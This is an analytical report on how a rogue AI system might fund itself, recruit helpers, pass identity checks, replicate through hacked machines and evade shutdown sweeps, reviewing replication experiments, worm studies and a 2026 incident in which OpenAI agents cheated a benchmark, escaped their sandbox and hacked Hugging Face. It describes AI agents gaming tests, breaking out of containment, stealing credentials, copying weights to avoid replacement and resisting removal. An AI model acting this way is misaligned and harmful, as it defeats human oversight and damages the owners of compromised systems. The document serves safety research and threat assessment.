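AI agents have earned far more from publicity than from blog posts. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that promoted the joke cryptocurrency GOAT and raised the value of its holding to over $1 million. But someone else had given it the wallet containing the tokens, and a novelty of this kind is hard to repeat. Qu and colleagues note that most similar agents depend on issuing joke currencies, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

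An AI system could also get money or computing power through crime. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for revenue might learn that fraud earns more than honest work, even if nobody designed it to commit fraud. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, though real people may be more suspicious. An AI system that hacks into other people's machines gets computing power without paying for it.

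Humans can block this conversion at the point of payout. Freelance sites can withhold payment from unverified accounts, and exchanges can refuse to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. These measures do little to stop a system that both earns and spends cryptocurrency.

### The self-funding condition

An AI system can pay for itself if its income covers its rent and also replaces what it loses:

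income per hour > rent per hour + (chance of loss per hour × cost of replacement)

Suppose a server costs $2 an hour to rent, and the system rents it through an account that costs $200 to replace and lasts an average of 500 hours before the cloud company closes it. Replacing accounts adds an average of $0.40 an hour ($200 ÷ 500), so the system has to earn more than $2.40 an hour to make a profit.

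This condition is the same as a reproduction number above one. If the system earns $3 an hour, it has $1 left after rent, so over the 500 hours that an account lasts it saves $500, which pays for 2.5 new accounts. At $2.40 an hour it saves enough for exactly one, and at $2.20 for only half of one, so it would eventually run out of accounts.

| Case | Rent per hour | Cost of replacement | Average hours between losses | Income needed per hour |
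|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | $2.00 | $200 | 500 | $2.40 |
| One H100, November 2026 | $2.95 | $200 | 500 | $3.35 |
| One H100, accounts closed sooner | $2.95 | $200 | 50 | $6.95 |
| One H100, accounts harder to replace | $2.95 | $2,000 | 500 | $6.95 |
| Eight H100s | $23.60 | $200 | 500 | $24.00 |

Closing accounts ten times as fast has the same effect as making each one ten times as expensive to replace, so banks and cloud companies can do whichever is easier. Neither has much effect on a system that already pays for eight GPUs, because its rent is much larger than its losses from closed accounts. To hurt such a system, closing an account would also have to make it lose something else, such as prepaid rent or several days' work.

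A system can meet the condition on average and still run out of money. A new system that earns $3 an hour and has no savings needs 200 hours to afford a second account, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the cloud company closes its first account before then. A system with a few thousand dollars in reserve could survive several such losses in a row, so a system is easier to stop when it has just started.

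*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) proposes a simpler test: whether an AI system can earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help, if a GPU costs $1 an hour. If it can, Segerie expects the number of copies to grow roughly exponentially before levelling off. The test makes self-funding look easier than it is, because an H100 now costs nearly $3 an hour and the test leaves out losses.

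A reply to Segerie's post argues that ordinary companies would use up the opportunity first. They would run similar agents legally and rent more servers for as long as this was profitable. The price of AI services would fall, or the price of computing power would rise, until the two were equal. In the example above, a rogue system would then earn $2 an hour but need $2.40 because, unlike its legal competitors, it has to keep replacing closed accounts.

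This is a good argument that a rogue system couldn't support itself through ordinary freelance work. It is weaker if the system steals its computing power, or if its income comes from fraud, where it doesn't have to undercut legal companies. Qu and colleagues add that an agent needn't make a profit at everything or all the time. A narrow specialty or a few good months might be enough.

### Self-sovereign agents

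Qu and colleagues use the term *self-sovereign agent* for an AI system that supports itself without continuing human involvement. They define it by four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it can carry out tasks without humans overseeing it as it works.
- *Resource autonomy*: it can obtain and spend enough money, computing power and services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself between machines, which makes it difficult for any single actor to shut it down.
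- *Adaptive capability*: it can change its methods or tools when conditions change.

They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and servers, and can stop the agent by ending the program or revoking its credentials. At level 2, the agent's expected revenue covers its costs, including model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. But it still depends on one host or account, so shutting that down stops the agent even if it has plenty of money. At level 3, the agent starts new copies faster than humans take them down. At level 4, it can also test and adopt changes to its own code and strategy, so it can keep going when platforms change their rules.

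A level 2 agent has plenty of money but no redundancy. For level 3, Qu and colleagues require new copies to appear faster than copies are removed, so the reproduction number rises above one at that level.

Cryptocurrency wallets, automated server rental, paid work by agents and automatic software updates all exist already, so Qu and colleagues conclude that somebody could soon combine them. They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists, and that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods in realistic conditions. Each part would also have to work while banks and cloud companies were trying to stop it, which Qu and colleagues don't test.

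Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents. They reply that central control affects how common the agents are but cannot rule them out. That may be true, but the agents would still die out if controls kept their reproduction number below one. Qu and colleagues' own proposals would tend to lower that number. They suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server purchases, making fully automated participation more costly, and requiring proof of a human customer in sensitive settings.

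Cryptocurrency matters to the argument because whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and no bank can freeze it. Some companies already accept cryptocurrency for servers and the use of AI models. An agent that earns and spends cryptocurrency might never need a bank account.

In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining cryptocurrency and AI. As they describe it, people can open cryptocurrency accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves, and payments are irreversible. A blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency, can also run programs. Because many computers maintain it, a program on it can stay available even if some of their operators try to block it. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. Some specialised hardware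 can also conceal which program a machine is running. An agent that used all of these would have no bank account to freeze and no single host to disconnect, and investigators would struggle to see what it was doing.

Such an agent would still be vulnerable because its model would need ordinary GPUs, which somebody owns. Blockchains are far too slow and expensive to run a large AI model. Allen and colleagues also describe the integration of AI and cryptocurrency as at a very early stage. They note that many projects that call themselves decentralised are not, and that researchers have yet to establish which of the threats are realistic. For now, cryptocurrency mostly protects an AI system's money, and the system loses that protection when it pays a seller who asks for identification.

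### Money or computing power into helpers

Helpers do what the AI system cannot do itself, or cannot do safely. The system recruits them by paying them, or by using a running copy to persuade or deceive them. They may do physical work, provide a delivery address or a signature, or object when humans try to shut the system down.

Paying people is the most direct way to get helpers. A website called RentaHuman already lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, and Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that uses human contractors to distribute drugs. The workers needn't know they are working for an AI system. Hiring sites can block this by checking who their clients are. Unlike servers, helpers also pose a risk to the system because they can change their minds and go to the police.

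Sympathisers help without payment because they like the system or think it deserves to continue. Surveys suggest that many people might feel this way. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33% of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Researchers at the Institute also studied an online community for users of CharacterAI, a companion app. Negative posts rose sharply during service outages, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. Some users clearly want a system back within hours of losing it, although that is very different from helping a rogue system.

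Firms can become helpers because they depend on a system or profit from it. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet for its own costs and pays part of any surplus into a wallet it shares with its developer. This gives the developer a financial reason to keep the copies running. If all the copies use a single shared wallet, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before fully independent wallets do, because developers profit from them.

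The reply to Segerie describes a similar route that breaks no rules and in which nobody would see the agent escape. A company sells AI services, rents more servers as it grows, lets its agent learn whatever increases profit, and eventually has the agent rent servers and start new copies because doing it by hand is a nuisance. The company can still shut down any copy that malfunctions. To prevent a shutdown, the agent would first have to win over the managers through payment, persuasion or blackmail, but they would already have a strong reason to keep it because shutting it down would end their income.

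Other AI systems can be helpers too, as when OpenAI's agents helped one another in the Hugging Face incident. Commerce between agents is becoming easier. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* describes x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. A consortium of payment companies has introduced another standard, the Agent Payments Protocol. With such tools, an AI system could buy work from another agent as easily as from a person. The other agent might have access to its owner's bank account. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. A rogue system that deceived such an agent could use an account whose owner had passed the identity check years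 before.

### How users brought back GPT-4o

In one well-known case, users' protests led a company to restore an AI system it had withdrawn. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's way of writing and others because they had come to regard it as a friend or partner. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would be able to use it again, and within days they could.

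GPT-4o remained available to them for another six months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

Users wanted a product back and OpenAI wanted to keep its customers, which explains these events without any plan by the model. The users still got the system's removal reversed, so an AI system may get this kind of help without recruiting anyone.

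The users had limited power because they did not have GPT-4o's weights and could only persuade OpenAI to run the model again. If the weights had been public, they could have run it themselves. OpenAI also had little reason to resist, because it had not withdrawn the model as an emergency measure. A government that believed a system was dangerous would probably not give in so quickly, though it might face protests from people who did not share that belief. Support for GPT-4o seems to have shrunk as users moved to newer models, so sympathisers may delay a shutdown more often than they prevent one. A six-month delay could still give a system with other holdings enough time to obtain more.

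### Helpers into accounts

A helper may have to show a passport and take a selfie to pass an identity check. The AI system can then use an account in the helper's name, or a company that can open more accounts.

In one RepliBench task, the AI Security Institute tested whether models could pass an identity check without human help. The models had to make a picture of a false identity card and a matching selfie, and get both past a simple simulated check. They failed completely. They often tried to draw the card from scratch with basic graphics software, with crude results. The Institute concluded that AI systems would face significant barriers to ordinary finance unless humans helped them. It also expected scores to improve substantially, because better image generators had appeared after the tests.

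A model can fail such a task even if it has the skill. In some RepliBench tests, models recognised that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or left out steps that seemed unethical. A model might leave out forging an identity card for that reason, but the crude drawings suggest that these models tried and could not do it.

Overall scores on the benchmark have risen since. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. We cannot tell from the combined figure how they did on the identity check. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at starting copies and keeping them running. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but the models it assessed are now more than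 a year old.

More recent evidence on identity checks comes from the financial industry. *When Anyone Can Be Anyone*, from ACAMS, an association of financial crime specialists, warns that fraudsters increasingly defeat selfie checks, including those meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Fraudsters also invent whole businesses to support a false identity, with websites, customer reviews and social media profiles that AI agents maintain. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured failure rate. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) quotes two industry leaders who say banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

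By late 2026, identity checks are still common but are probably a much weaker barrier than they were when the Institute ran its first tests. How much weaker is uncertain without a newer test of the same kind. An AI system that cannot forge an identity can instead find a helper with genuine papers, or deal only with sellers who don't ask for identification.

These alternatives affect what RepliBench can show. The Institute reasons that a model probably cannot replicate by itself if it fails any of the necessary tasks, but a task is necessary only if nothing else can take its place. Black and colleagues acknowledge this by saying that the ability to replicate could soon emerge "with human assistance". Failing the identity check is strong evidence of safety if the system has no helper and every seller asks for identification, but weak evidence if the system has even one willing helper.

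Banks have also begun to serve AI agents openly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company, has introduced a business account that lets agents move money under set permissions. PYMNTS's *Sumsub Adds AI Agent Verification to Know Your Agent Framework* describes a tool from Sumsub, an identity verification firm, that connects an agent's activity to a verified human. If banks and cloud companies all required such a connection, an agent with no human behind it could not open an account with them. But the tool can confirm only that the human exists, not whether the human is directing the agent or following its instructions.

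A helper who has opened one bank account for an AI can usually open another, so a single helper may bring in many holdings. Requiring a name on each account still helps investigators, because all of these holdings depend on the same person. If the banks share the helper's name with one another, they can close every account in a day.

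## Copies: what the replication experiments show

An AI system that loses its accounts and helpers can still recover if a copy of it is running somewhere. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how well AI systems can copy themselves. In the early tests, the systems already had access to the target machine, while later tests required them to break in first. The systems have improved quickly, but each experiment made some part of the task easier than it would be in the real world.

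### What has to be copied

A working copy of an AI agent needs the weights, the software that runs them, and a *harness*, the program through which a model uses tools such as a command line. It also needs instructions stating the model's goal. The weights take up almost all the space. For the largest model that copied itself in the experiments below, they take up about 119 gigabytes, while the instructions fit on a page or two.

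Some other holdings are also only text. A system can send a password or the secret key of a cryptocurrency wallet along with the copy. This doesn't double its money, since the original and the copy then draw on the same wallet.

A system can send everything a new copy needs except the hardware to run it. A surviving copy can restore the others only if it finds another machine with enough memory, rents it or breaks into it, and starts the model there before losing its current machine. A 119-gigabyte model needs two H100s, and most computers have no comparable hardware.

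### Breaking in first

In 2025, Pan and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the agent direct access to the target machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. This showed that a fairly small public model could install itself on a new machine, but the experiment did not test whether it could gain access to one on its own.

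In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, added a break-in to the replication test. Each run began with two simulated machines on an isolated network, one running the agent and the other running a website with a security flaw that the researchers had planted. They used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break in, find login details and set up a working copy of a model. A run counted as a success only if the model on the second machine then answered questions.

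| Model | Whose weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
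| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% in May 2025 to 81% in February 2026. The newest Claude and GPT models in the table are from early 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

The 81% is the success rate for copying a different model, not for self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen3.5-122B to copy. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, the copy was a Qwen model, which succeeds only 19% of the time, so the second generation would be much less capable than the first.

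Breaking in was seldom the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the second machine in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of its runs but found the model files it had to copy in only 26%. Many of its attempts failed when the agent that had broken in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. Later failures usually happened because transfers took too long or an agent filled its context window. Better harnesses could fix such problems without any improvement in the models.

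The rates in the table also exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B declined the task in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. A refusal ends a line of copies just as a crash does, and if refusals count as failures, the two models' success rates fall to 7% and 15%. But the refusals depended on how the researchers worded the task, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

The websites were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Each also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agents knew the name of the machine to attack, so they didn't have to search for one. The Palisade researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into, but they did not test this.

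### Copies of copies

A position grows only if the copies can also copy themselves. To test this, Palisade saved the machine that a successful agent had set up and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

A copied file of weights is identical to the original, so the decline does not mean that copies get worse. The later targets had different flaws, and each replica had to work with whatever setup the previous agent had left behind. The rates are also based on only nine, ten and six successes. The model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step and in none at the second, which again suggests that the circumstances of each step affected the results.

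With one attempt at each step, the chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). The chain would almost always break unless the agents could retry.

Palisade also ran a chain on four ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and left it alone. It broke into the second, copied its weights and instructions there and started the copy, which did the same to the third. The fourth machine was running a working copy after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the researchers ended the experiment. They had set up each machine so that the same name always led to the next target.

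This chain shows that three successive copies are possible without human help, but one success is not enough to estimate how often such chains succeed. In the simulated version, when agents had to start the next attack themselves, they produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

### A worm that runs on the machines it takes over

A *worm* is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017. Like other worms of its time, it relied on flaws its makers had chosen in advance, so defenders could stop it by repairing those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine.

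Researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and household-style devices, and let it run for seven days without human help. Over 15 runs, it gained administrator control of an average of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

Only five of the machines were meant to have GPUs. A copy on any other machine has the agent software but not the model, so it sends its prompts to a GPU machine that the worm has already taken over. If that machine is busy or gone, the copy uses another. Copies also share the passwords they find, and they reserve targets so that two copies don't attack the same one.

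This is the clearest experimental example so far of mutually reinforcing holdings. GPU machines run the reasoning for the other copies, which find passwords and reach more machines, including more GPUs. Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has no single point of failure and that, whichever machines defenders disable, the rest can keep running and retake the ones that were cleaned.

That cannot be true of every subset, because if defenders removed all the machines that run the model, the remaining copies would have no model to reason with. In this network, defenders would have to find the five GPU machines and the one the attack started from, which is much easier than finding twenty. The week-long runs did not measure how well the worm recovered from a cleanup, only how far it spread. Its ability to retake machines is inferred from the design, though the inference is reasonable.

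Guan and colleagues had too few GPUs to give each simulated network its own, so in the main runs every copy used a shared pool. The worm therefore didn't have to install its model on the GPU machines it took over. In a separate test with real GPUs, it installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would have from a single GPU machine.

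The researchers also gave the worm a lot of help. At first the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install software on unfamiliar machines. The researchers then wrote tools that packaged the worm, installed what it needed and started it. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had broken into. A human attacker could supply similar tools, which every copy would carry, but an AI system acting alone would have to write them itself.

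Every machine had at least one planted flaw, which is not true of a real office. But repairing a fixed list of flaws may not be enough against this kind of worm. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. After reading public descriptions of these flaws, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. Defenders would probably notice such a worm, but a criminal would have no reason to leave out concealment. The worm sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers put their containment measures on a separate layer that it could not reach. These changes could also make the copies less alike, so defenders could not rely on a single behavior to find them all.

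### Television boxes

The worm still needed GPUs like those in datacentres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether much cheaper hardware would be enough. Their post is the source of the company's warning that AI agents could spread through household devices.

One experiment used 15 Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each, to run Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters. No single box had enough memory for the model, so it was split across all 15. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

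*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the researchers divided and installed the model themselves and that the boxes shared a local network. Hijacked boxes in 15 homes would have to exchange data over the internet, which would probably be even slower.

The same article gives the researchers' estimate for Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, many of them cheap television boxes. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together they would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s costs about $118 an hour at November 2026 prices, so a system with a modest income could rent the same power openly. The advantage of the hijacked devices is that they belong to roughly a million or more owners, and no rental company can cut off access to them.

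In a second test, a small model with nine billion parameters set up another model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, which ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card.

Later copies also benefited from earlier ones' experience. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The improvement came from a text file, with no change to the weights. An AI system that keeps such notes could raise its own reproduction number without becoming more capable in any other way.

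The third test came closest to full replication. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, cut them off from the internet, and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

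Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days.

In a home experiment, Saxton (2026), *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a Gemma model with one billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer with four gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second while the computer went on controlling the lights. It passed six of eight checks, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list of devices it was allowed to control. A version four times as large would have left too little memory for the computer's normal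 job. This suggests that an intruder on such a device could either run a small, error-prone model unnoticed, or take over the whole device and risk the owner noticing that the lights had stopped working.

### Critics of the Anthropic study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected the next day that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to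 watch for when models acquire such abilities.

The objection about passwords is correct, and Zhou and Freeman concede it. They describe the result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices, many of which are better protected. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Another limit, more serious for the claim about shutting such a system down, is that the test depended on a central server. As The Dispute Index explains, the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The model it installed on the devices had eight billion parameters, a size at which models still fail to complete the whole task. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread even with all eight devices infected, so the test had the central off switch that the post warns a real replicator would lack.

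In Palisade's experiments, Qwen models broke into other machines, installed their own weights and started copies that did the same. Kurtzer also wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, which is a fair description of the eight-machine test but not of the research as a whole.

The evidence on whether AI systems would copy themselves without instructions comes mostly from older models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reviews several studies of models under pressure. Some models tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned they would be replaced. In another study, over half of the models tested attempted to replicate when their task put them under operational pressure. Researchers also trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to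 take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had reported no spontaneous attempts at replication by late 2025. Current models may have no lasting tendency to replicate unprompted. But a person who wants a worm can tell a model to spread, as every research team above did, and the copies will be just as hard to remove as if the model had spread unprompted.

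### Why a success rate is not a reproduction number

It is tempting to read an 81% success rate as a reproduction number of 0.81, just below the threshold, and 6% as safely below it. But a success rate describes one attempt, while the reproduction number counts all the copies that a copy makes before somebody removes it:

reproduction number = attempts before removal × share of targets that are suitable × success rate on a suitable target

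Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. It also cites a report by the security company Mandiant, which found that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy would make 240 attempts in ten days.

| Success rate on a suitable target | Attempts before removal | Share of targets that are suitable | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
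| 81% | 1 | All | 0.81 |
| 6% | 240 | All | 14.4 |
| 6% | 240 | 1 in 100 | 0.14 |
| 81% | 240 | 1 in 100 | 1.9 |
| 81% | 24 | 1 in 100 | 0.19 |

The experiments measured only the first column. Palisade's agents always faced a suitable target, and no defenders were looking for the agents. The share of real targets that are suitable could be one in a hundred or one in a million, and replication outside the experiments depends on that share as much as on the model's skill.

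Guan and colleagues' worm succeeded in 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine, but by retrying for a week it gained control of about 70% of the machines. Retrying has limits, though. The worm never gained control of some machines during that week, and once it had taken the easy ones, it had few left to try.

GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its runs, but this does not rule out occasional success. By a standard statistical rule, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5%, which would give roughly eight copies in 240 attempts on suitable targets. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, it will still have no copies after 240 attempts.

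Defenders affect the result too. Suppose the number of infected household devices doubles every three days. If nobody intervened, one infected device would become more than a million in two months. To keep the number level, defenders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected devices every day, and the owner of a television box may not know that it is infected or how to clean it. But if the manufacturer could close the security hole on every box with one update, the worm would lose all of them at once.

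### A backup nobody can revoke

In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the first machine to the second. In some, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and instead downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often.

Agents that do this don't need to store a copy of the weights. If humans delete every file on an AI system's servers, the next copy can still download the same model. Hugging Face could remove the model, which would eliminate the easiest source, but people who have already downloaded it can put it back online. Public weights are therefore part of the system's food set, in the chemists' sense, and a sweep cannot remove them.

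A fresh download of an open-weight model lacks the passwords, notes and instructions of the system that humans shut down. It also lacks any harmful goals that system acquired through extra training. It may also refuse the job, as Qwen3.5-122B did in most of its first-step runs. Investigators may therefore most need to find the short file that holds the instructions and notes, along with any machine where a copy is still running.

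The backup also makes it hard to say when such a system is gone. Even if investigators removed every copy of an AI worm, someone who had kept the instructions could restart it a year later with weights from a public website. The worm could not have restored itself, but humans would face the same problem again.

### Frontier weights, small models and text files

How hard it is to remove a copy depends a great deal on what kind of copy it is.

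| | Frontier model | Small open-weight model | Agent defined by a text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system must copy | Secret weights, possibly several terabytes | Public weights, up to about 120 gigabytes | A few pages of text and some software |
| Hardware the copy needs | Dozens of datacentre GPUs | One or two GPUs, or a group of cheap devices | Almost any computer with an internet connection |
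| Who can stop it | The datacentre's operator | The owner of each machine | The company that runs the model |

The most capable models are the hardest to copy. Nolan reports that some may have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte each, five trillion parameters take up five terabytes, which would take about 14 hours to send at 100 megabytes a second. A rogue system would first have to steal the weights and then find GPUs to run them on. Losing its only datacentre would end such a system unless it had a stored copy and somewhere else to run it.

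A frontier system could avoid the problem by leaving a smaller model behind, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests. The smaller model would have the instructions but much less skill. Whether this counts as the original surviving depends on whether the smaller model could carry out the original's plans.

Small open-weight models are much easier to place, and most of the evidence above concerns them. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, but running one is expensive and takes considerable skill.

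The third kind of copy doesn't require the agent to copy a model's weights. Many AI agents consist of ordinary software and a few text files that describe the agent's personality, aims and memories. Each time the agent makes a decision, the software sends this text to a model on a company's servers and acts on the answer. To copy itself, the agent only has to copy the files to another computer and get access to a model from there. If the files total 20 kilobytes, they are about six million times smaller than the weights of Qwen3.5-122B. An agent could hide them in an email or a public web page.

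None of the experiments above tested this kind of agent directly, but parts of them come close. The copies of Guan and colleagues' worm on machines without GPUs were such agents, except that they used a stolen model instead of a paid one. The notes that raised the success rate in Anthropic's test were likewise plain text that one copy left for the next.

People in online forums disagree about how dangerous such agents would be. One argument is that most would support themselves by doing useful work, so people would be glad to have them and trade with them. Another is that an agent would soon give each copy a slightly different text to see which did better, and a family of related agents would then fill every niche where such an agent can survive. A filter that recognised the original text might miss its descendants, though the variation could also produce many copies that work badly or drop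 the original aims.

These agents are easy to copy, but they depend on the company that runs their model. Every decision they make passes through that company's servers, where the company can read it, and closing an account stops every copy that uses it. A company that could recognise the agents by their behaviour might stop thousands of copies in an afternoon without knowing where any of the files were. The agents could move to a rival company, or to one of the many firms that rent out open-weight models and may check their customers less. To stop them all, the companies would have to share what they knew, and even then the files would remain on computers that nobody had searched.

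## Why humans miss some of what an AI system holds

A sweep revokes only the holdings on the inventory, and even ten missed holdings may be enough for an AI system to recover. Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is to make the inventory complete. OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to find out what their own models had done on other people's computers. Both companies had extensive records of the models' actions, but weeks after they began looking, both were still finding actions they had missed. People investigating a rogue system would usually have much less information.

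### What makes a holding hard to list

No single organisation can see everything an AI system holds. A bank can list its own accounts and a cloud company its own servers, but neither knows about the other's customers, and investigators have to know which companies to ask. If the system has broken into a server, the owner may not have noticed.

Many holdings are also in someone else's name, such as the helper's prepaid server in the opening example. The cloud company's records show a customer who pays on time and contain nothing about an AI system, so investigators can find that server only through the helper.

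People usually find a holding through its activity, such as a server's traffic or an account's payments. A stored password or a spare copy of the weights is inactive until the system uses it, and may leave no trace before then.

Other holdings appear only in the system's own records, such as a log of the commands it ran or a file of passwords. If the system has not changed these records, investigators who seize them can list dozens of holdings in an hour.

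A single holding can be hard to find for all these reasons. Suppose an agent finds a stranger's leaked password and writes it down for later. The account is in the stranger's name, the agent has not used it yet, and the only evidence is in the agent's notes. OpenAI's agents collected many passwords of this kind.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to break in through that flaw. The agents ran in closed environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident that followed, an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model,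 also took part.

The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could all download software from a shared internal server, and they found they could also leave each other messages there. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet.

There they found passwords and access tokens (which work like passwords) that people had exposed by mistake. Some belonged to users of Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find answers or clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

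### How the inventory grew

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had detected and stopped an AI agent on its systems, but OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were behind the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

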